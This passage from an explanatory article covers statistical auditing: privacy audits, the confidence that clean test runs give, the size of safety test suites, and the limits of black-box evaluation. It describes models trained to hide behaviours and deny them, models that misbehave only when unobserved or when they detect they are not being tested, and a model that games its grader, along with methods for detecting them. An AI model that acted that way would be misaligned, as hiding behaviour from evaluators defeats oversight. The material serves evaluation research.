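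Xiang and colleagues compare the audit with a benchmark in which each coin passes separately through a noisy channel that leaks exactly as much as the curve allows, and the auditor makes the best possible guess from each output. They prove that dependence between guesses can't help the auditor beat this benchmark. They then calculate how many errors the r most confident of n guesses would contain in the benchmark, which accounts for the fact that confident guesses should contain fewer errors than typical ones. The auditor rejects the curve if the real audit has so few errors that the benchmark would do as well at most 5% of the time.

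They report lower bounds that match the true privacy loss for several standard programs, including one that adds normal noise to a random subsample of the data. Earlier one-run methods gave very weak bounds for that program. Even so, no analysis can get a tight bound from an attack whose guesses are little better than chance.

An auditor who rejects a curve may not have refuted the corresponding pair (ε, δ). Any program that satisfies the curve for normal noise also satisfies the pair, but a program can satisfy the pair without satisfying the curve. Testing the curve is therefore appropriate if the developer claimed it, or if the auditor has good reason to believe that the program's noise has the assumed form.

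### Stopping the audit early

*Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to privacy audits. The auditor repeatedly draws a pair of outputs, one from each of two datasets, and measures the two error rates of an attack. The audit stops when both rates lie below the claimed curve even after adding a margin for chance, which is wide enough to allow for repeated checks. The audit can also improve the attack as outputs accumulate.

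They tested it on small programs that publish the average of a dataset with added noise. The flawed versions calculate the average using the exact number of records, while the private versions add noise to that number. The table compares the average number of samples needed to detect the flaw with figures that Kutta and colleagues quote from an earlier sequential audit by González and colleagues (2025). Both methods detected the flaw in every run.

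| Type of noise | Claimed ε | Kutta and colleagues | González and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 59 | 264 |
| Normal | 0.1 | 68 | 562 |
| Laplace | 0.01 | 86 | 331 |
| Laplace | 0.1 | 114 | 920 |

Kutta and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to testing a whole curve, but part of it may come from testing a stricter claim, for the reason given above. Their false-alarm guarantee is approximate and becomes exact as the initial sample grows. On the private programs, false alarms occurred in 0.1% to 5.8% of 1,000 runs, which is compatible with the intended 5%. The earlier method raised no false alarms, which suggests it was more conservative than necessary.

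They also applied the method to a single training run of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 canaries, for which the theoretical ε was 6.56. They resampled the canaries' scores 250 times to see how the audit's result would vary.

| Claimed ε | Share of audits that refuted the claim |
|---|---|
| 6.56 | 0% |
| 5.41 | about 35% |
| 4.88 | more than 99.5% |

For the claim of 4.88, the audits used fewer than 3,000 scores on average, and about half stopped within 2,000. Larger breaches took only a few hundred scores to detect. All 250 audits drew on the same trained model, so these figures don't show how results would vary between training runs. The method also treats the canaries' scores as nearly independent, an assumption that Steinke and colleagues had avoided.

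Stopping a one-run audit early saves only the work of scoring canaries, because training is already complete. Stopping early saves far more in an audit like the one by Tramèr and colleagues, where each extra trial requires training another model.

### Programs without privacy that pass

A failed attack doesn't confirm the claim. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even if their image had not exposed a leak, another image might have, because the guarantee covers every image. In a one-run audit, even the best possible attack can miss a complete lack of privacy. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) gives three examples, all programs for which no finite ε holds.

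| Program | What it publishes | Best average share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name and Shame | One record, chosen at random | Approaches 50% as the number of guesses grows |
| All or Nothing | The whole dataset with probability p, otherwise nothing | 50% + p/2 |
| XOR | Whether the number of 1s in a list of 0s and 1s is odd or even | 50% |

Name and Shame exposes one person completely, but the auditor has to guess at random about many others. XOR reveals any record to someone who knows all the others. Differential privacy protects against such a person, but the auditor in a one-run audit starts out knowing none of the coins. Keinan and colleagues call this problem interference, because the records' effects obscure one another.

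A one-run audit provably cannot approach the true ε unless, as canaries are added, the number of records that the output exposes almost as much as ε allows keeps growing. Programs that process each record separately meet this condition. Ordinary private training may not, because it sums the gradients of many examples.

Steinke and colleagues reduced interference by giving each canary its own coordinate, one of the numbers that make up a gradient. Keinan and colleagues found that sharing coordinates can work better, because extra canaries give the auditor more guesses to choose from. In a simulation with 1,000 coordinates, a true ε of 2 and 100 guesses, eight canaries per coordinate raised the average lower bound from 0.49 to 0.62. Beyond a certain number of canaries per coordinate, interference outweighed the benefit.

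They also proposed showing the auditor each coin's result after the auditor guesses it. The auditor can then subtract the known canaries from the total and make better guesses about the rest. The test remains valid because its limit on each guess already allows for knowledge of the earlier coins. In a simplified version of private training, the ordinary bound fell once there were more than five canaries per coordinate, while the bound from the adaptive test kept rising.

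Adaptive guessing doesn't help with All or Nothing, because the auditor still sees only one output. If the program publishes the dataset in 1% of runs, a one-run audit has a 99% chance of missing the leak. An auditor would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

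## What does it mean when no violation is found?

The 299 runs in the last example come from a calculation that applies to any test without a violation. If the assistant's violation rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without a violation is

(1 − p)^n

If the violation rate is exactly 1%, an evaluator has a 61% chance of finding no violations in 50 tasks, so that result gives little reason to believe that the rate is lower. With 299 tasks, the chance is just under 5%.

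Failing to refute a claim doesn't confirm it. In the 300-task test of the 1% claim, six violations are one too few to show that the bound is broken, but they are compatible with a true rate as high as 3.9%. To confirm the claim, a test must reject the reversed null hypothesis, p > 1%.

### How many clean trials confirm a limit

The evaluator can reject the reversed null hypothesis after a clean run if a system exactly at the limit p₀ would produce such a run with probability at most α. Solving (1 − p₀)^n ≤ α for n gives

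n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀)

| Claimed limit | Clean trials needed at α = 5% | Clean trials needed at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

After n trials with no violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for a small rate p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is slightly lower. It is 13.9% instead of 15% after 20 trials, and 0.99% instead of 1% after 300. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

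Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes guidance that recommends it for estimating the frequency of side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. According to the article, the result can exceed the real frequency. The bound depends only on the size of the trial, so if none of 100 patients has the side effect, the upper bound is about 3% even if the side effect is extremely rare.

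The rule also assumes independent trials. If each prompt either always fails or never does, as in the earlier example of 30 prompts with ten runs each, 300 clean runs exclude only failure rates above 9.5%.

### Making the developer prove the claim

An assistant well within the limit can easily fail a short test. If the test has 299 tasks and allows no violations, an assistant needs a true rate of about 0.075% or lower to have at least an 80% chance of passing. A longer test can allow some violations. With about 1,940 tasks and at most 12 violations allowed, an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 82% of the time, while an assistant at the limit still passes at most 5% of the time.

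*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, develops tests of this kind for dangerous capabilities. Each trial is an attempt to get the model to do something dangerous, and the evaluator has to show that the success rate is below a safety threshold. The paper derives exact tests for a fixed number of trials and a sequential version based on Wald's test. When the capability is absent, the sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

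The saving is similar in the running example. If Wald's test compares rates of 1% and 0.5%, an assistant with a 0.5% rate needs about 1,230 tasks on average by his approximation, 37% fewer than in the fixed test. An assistant that never commits a violation passes after about 550 tasks. But a sequential test can't confirm the 1% limit before task 299, because an assistant exactly at the limit has more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter run without a violation.

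Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt the Bonferroni correction, and the related Simes correction, to evaluations of several capabilities at once. If a developer lists which of ten capabilities a model lacks, Bonferroni raises the requirement for a 1% threshold from 299 clean trials to 528 for each capability. A developer who claims only that the model lacks all ten doesn't need the correction, because that claim requires all ten tests to succeed. If the model has even one of the capabilities, the test for that one limits the chance of error to 5%.

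Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For example, 50 failed attempts exclude only success rates above 5.8%.

### How much a clean result changes the odds

Even a test that meets the 5% standard doesn't make the claim 95% probable. Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing a higher rate, p_u, which would mean elevated risk, with a lower rate, p_s, which would be acceptable. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

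Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

For 299 clean trials and rates of 1% and 0.5%, this factor is 0.22. Someone who began with even odds would still give the 1% rate a probability of 18%. The evidence is modest because a clean run is also fairly unlikely at a rate of 0.5%.

With these rates, it takes 458 clean trials to change the odds tenfold. If both rates were ten times lower, it would take about ten times as many. Kaur suggests basing the required change on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the clean result has to change the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

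With a maximum of N trials, a clean result can't shift the odds by the required factor if the higher rate is below about

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

where r is the lower rate divided by the higher one, and τ is the largest acceptable value of Λ₀. Kaur's example assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 trials. With r = 0.5, a clean result then can't even halve the odds of rates below about 1 in 72,000. For a hundredfold change, the boundary is about 1 in 11,000.

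This boundary depends on the trial budget Kaur assumes, and ten times as many trials would lower it by a factor of ten. It also applies only to trials that are about equally likely to reveal a problem. The methods in the section on rare failures concentrate trials on risky tasks, so they can refute a claim with fewer trials. Confirming a limit that way is harder, because finding no failures on bank-detail tasks doesn't show how often the assistant fails on other tasks.

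Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For 520 prompts and a lower rate half the higher one, this is true when the higher rate is above about 0.13%. But when the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the lower rate, as in the first section's comparison of 1% and 0.5%. The two results favour different rates, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

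### Are existing test suites large enough?

Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. The table shows, for three of the suite sizes, the chance that a model with a given harm rate would produce no harmful output.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts (XSTest) | 520 prompts (AdvBench) | 2,100 prompts (SafetyBench subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
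| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to confirm a limit of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. To detect the difference between a model with a 0.5% harm rate and one with a 1% rate, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. AdvBench would give 23% power, and the largest suite 59%.

These figures are calculated from each suite's size and assumed harm rates, not from tests of models on the suites. The calculation treats the suites as interchangeable, although XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both problems. The audit is therefore good evidence about how small the suites are for testing rare failures, but it doesn't rank their quality.

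Many prompts in the suites are variations on a template, so they may provide less evidence than their number suggests. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and finding no violations would exclude only rates above roughly 2%. Readers often can't calculate any bound. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials, and even that result lacked the information needed to adjust for correlation.

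### Could the test have found a violation?

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects when they report that a treatment had none. For an AI system, Kaur recommends answering this with a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour being tested for. The evaluator runs the same procedure on the control and records how often the procedure detects the behaviour.

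If the procedure detects only a fifth of violations, confirming the 1% limit takes 1,497 clean tasks instead of 299. An evaluator who ran no control wouldn't know that 299 were too few.

Kaur describes a red-team campaign by its chance of succeeding against an unsafe model, q₁, and its chance of succeeding against an acceptable one, q₀. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If q₀ is 85%, it multiplies them by only 1.5, even though q₁ is unchanged. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires knowing q₀ as well as q₁.

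Both q₁ and q₀ have to be measured. If the procedure succeeds in 18 of 20 campaigns against the control, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is about 72%. With q₁ at that bound and q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign lowers the odds of a violation by a factor of only about 3, compared with 9 if q₁ equals the observed 90%. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none publish the detection rate.

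In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models that could serve as controls. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. They had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour each time. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which uses another model to write varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

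The detection rate depended heavily on the behaviour. The chat-only agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When the agent also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the first behaviour in 37 investigations and the second in 41. An evaluator who tested the procedure on only one of these behaviours could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which version was better. These figures also give no value for q₀, because the agent always makes ten guesses, even when it has found nothing.

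A control that fails too readily makes the procedure look more sensitive than it is. For example, a single run of Khurdi's change-request task is far more likely to expose Llama 3.3 70B than Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators should also check that a control still shows its behaviour in the form they use. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made this check before using AuditBench models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, and kept the seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough.

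### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

Even a sensitive procedure with thousands of trials can miss a failure whose trigger seldom occurs in the test. Suppose the assistant takes a prohibited action whenever a task contains real bank account numbers, and never otherwise. Such tasks make up 20% of real use, but the test uses mostly invented data, and only one test task in 10,000 contains a real account number. The violation rate is therefore 20% in real use but only 0.01% in the test.

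An evaluator who runs 1,000 test tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no violation. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3%, which is correct for the test tasks but far too low for real use. Running 29,956 tasks gives a 95% chance of at least one violation, but the expected number is only about three. The evaluator would still conclude the rate was well below 1%, unless someone examined the violations and noticed the account numbers.

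Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that better statistics can't solve this problem. Let ε be the trigger's share of test inputs, δ its share of inputs in use, and L the difference it makes to the violation rate. The evaluator draws m test inputs at random, sees only the system's outputs, and estimates the violation rate in use. For at least one of two systems, one safe and one with the trigger, the estimate's average error is at least

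(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof compares two systems that behave identically except when the trigger is present. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test input contains the trigger, so the evaluator sees the same results from both systems and must give them the same estimate, although their true rates differ by δL. In the example, L is 1 and the true rates are 0% and 20%. With 1,000 tasks, the formula gives an error of at least 4.5 percentage points. A more direct version of the argument doubles this to 9 points, because when two rates are 20 points apart, a single estimate must be off by at least 10 points on average across the two systems.

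The situation is worse if the system can tell when an evaluator is testing it. The trigger is then the absence of a test, which occurs in almost all real use and almost never in an evaluation. With ε = 0 and δ = 100%, the minimum error no longer falls as the number of tests grows. A positive control doesn't help much either because, as Kaur points out, a control that misbehaves during tests makes the procedure look more sensitive than it is to a system that hides its behaviour.

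This is a worst-case result. Srivastava states that it doesn't imply that ordinary models have such triggers, although triggers can arise without deception. One of his examples is a self-driving car that developers rarely test in snow and then sell in a snowy region.

The result is also much weaker for evaluators who choose their inputs. Srivastava's bound for them uses a trigger placed at random, which is on average no more common in use than in testing. With ε at one in 10,000 and 1,000 queries, the guaranteed error is only about 0.002 percentage points. Srivastava relies on cryptography to show that searching can fail when the trigger is common in use. In that construction, real inputs carry a code that an evaluator can't produce without a secret key, and so could search ordinary inputs for years without finding the trigger.

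### Evidence that gets around the limit

An evaluator can confirm a limit from test inputs that are similar enough to real ones. Suppose no kind of task is more than w times as common in use as in the test. The violation rate in use is then at most w times the test rate, so to confirm a 1% limit, the evaluator must show that the test rate is below 1%/w. That takes 2,995 clean tasks if w is 10, and about 600,000 in the account-number example, where w is 2,000. The evaluator has to get w from information about real use, because no number of clean tests can establish it. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies a more general problem, in which one set of tests has to support a claim about several environments. The number of tests needed again depends on how much the environments differ, as measured by the χ²-radius.

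Srivastava's bound assumes that the evaluator has no inputs from real use. If the evaluator had a random sample of recorded tasks, the trigger would be as common in the test as in use, and the 20% violation rate would be obvious within a few dozen trials. This works only if the assistant can't tell that the tasks are recordings and if future use resembles past use. If it can tell, the evaluator has to score its behaviour in live use, as the monitoring methods described earlier do, and a violation may harm someone before the evaluator finds it.

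Access to the system's internals may reveal a trigger that its outputs hide. Srivastava analyses a probe, a program that reads a model's internal activations and judges whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality γ is Youden's J, the measure used earlier for graders. To estimate the violation rate within ε_R with failure probability η, his theorem requires

18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from real use, and as many from testing. For γ = 0.8, a margin of one percentage point and η = 5%, that is about 1.5 million of each. An evaluator who could score the outputs from real use directly would need only about 18,400 by the same kind of bound. The escape therefore comes largely from having real inputs, and the probe is useful mainly when scoring the outputs is impractical. Even 1.5 million is optimistic, because the proof counts every test input as information about the violation rate under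 the trigger, although very few of them contain it.

Kane and colleagues instead finetune the finished model, training it further on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. They update only a small, random share of the parameters that finetuning would normally adjust. They hypothesize that a model that already has the behaviour will learn to show it more readily than one that doesn't. The auditor has to specify the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it.

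They trained five small models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their responses, and paired each with a control that always behaved well. None of ten kinds of attack distinguished the models from their controls. After they finetuned 5% of the parameters, each of the five models showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero.

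The method requires a comparable model or set of behaviours as a control, and permission to train the model being tested. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. A positive result gives an evaluator a reason to search for the trigger, but it can't show that the model breaks a 1% limit, because the method doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in use.

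*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a detector that works without prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour or its trigger. One of its test cases is a model trained to exploit how its answers were graded. Nearly all of that model's extra training concerned grading, so the detector may have picked up the training itself instead of a hidden tendency to cheat.
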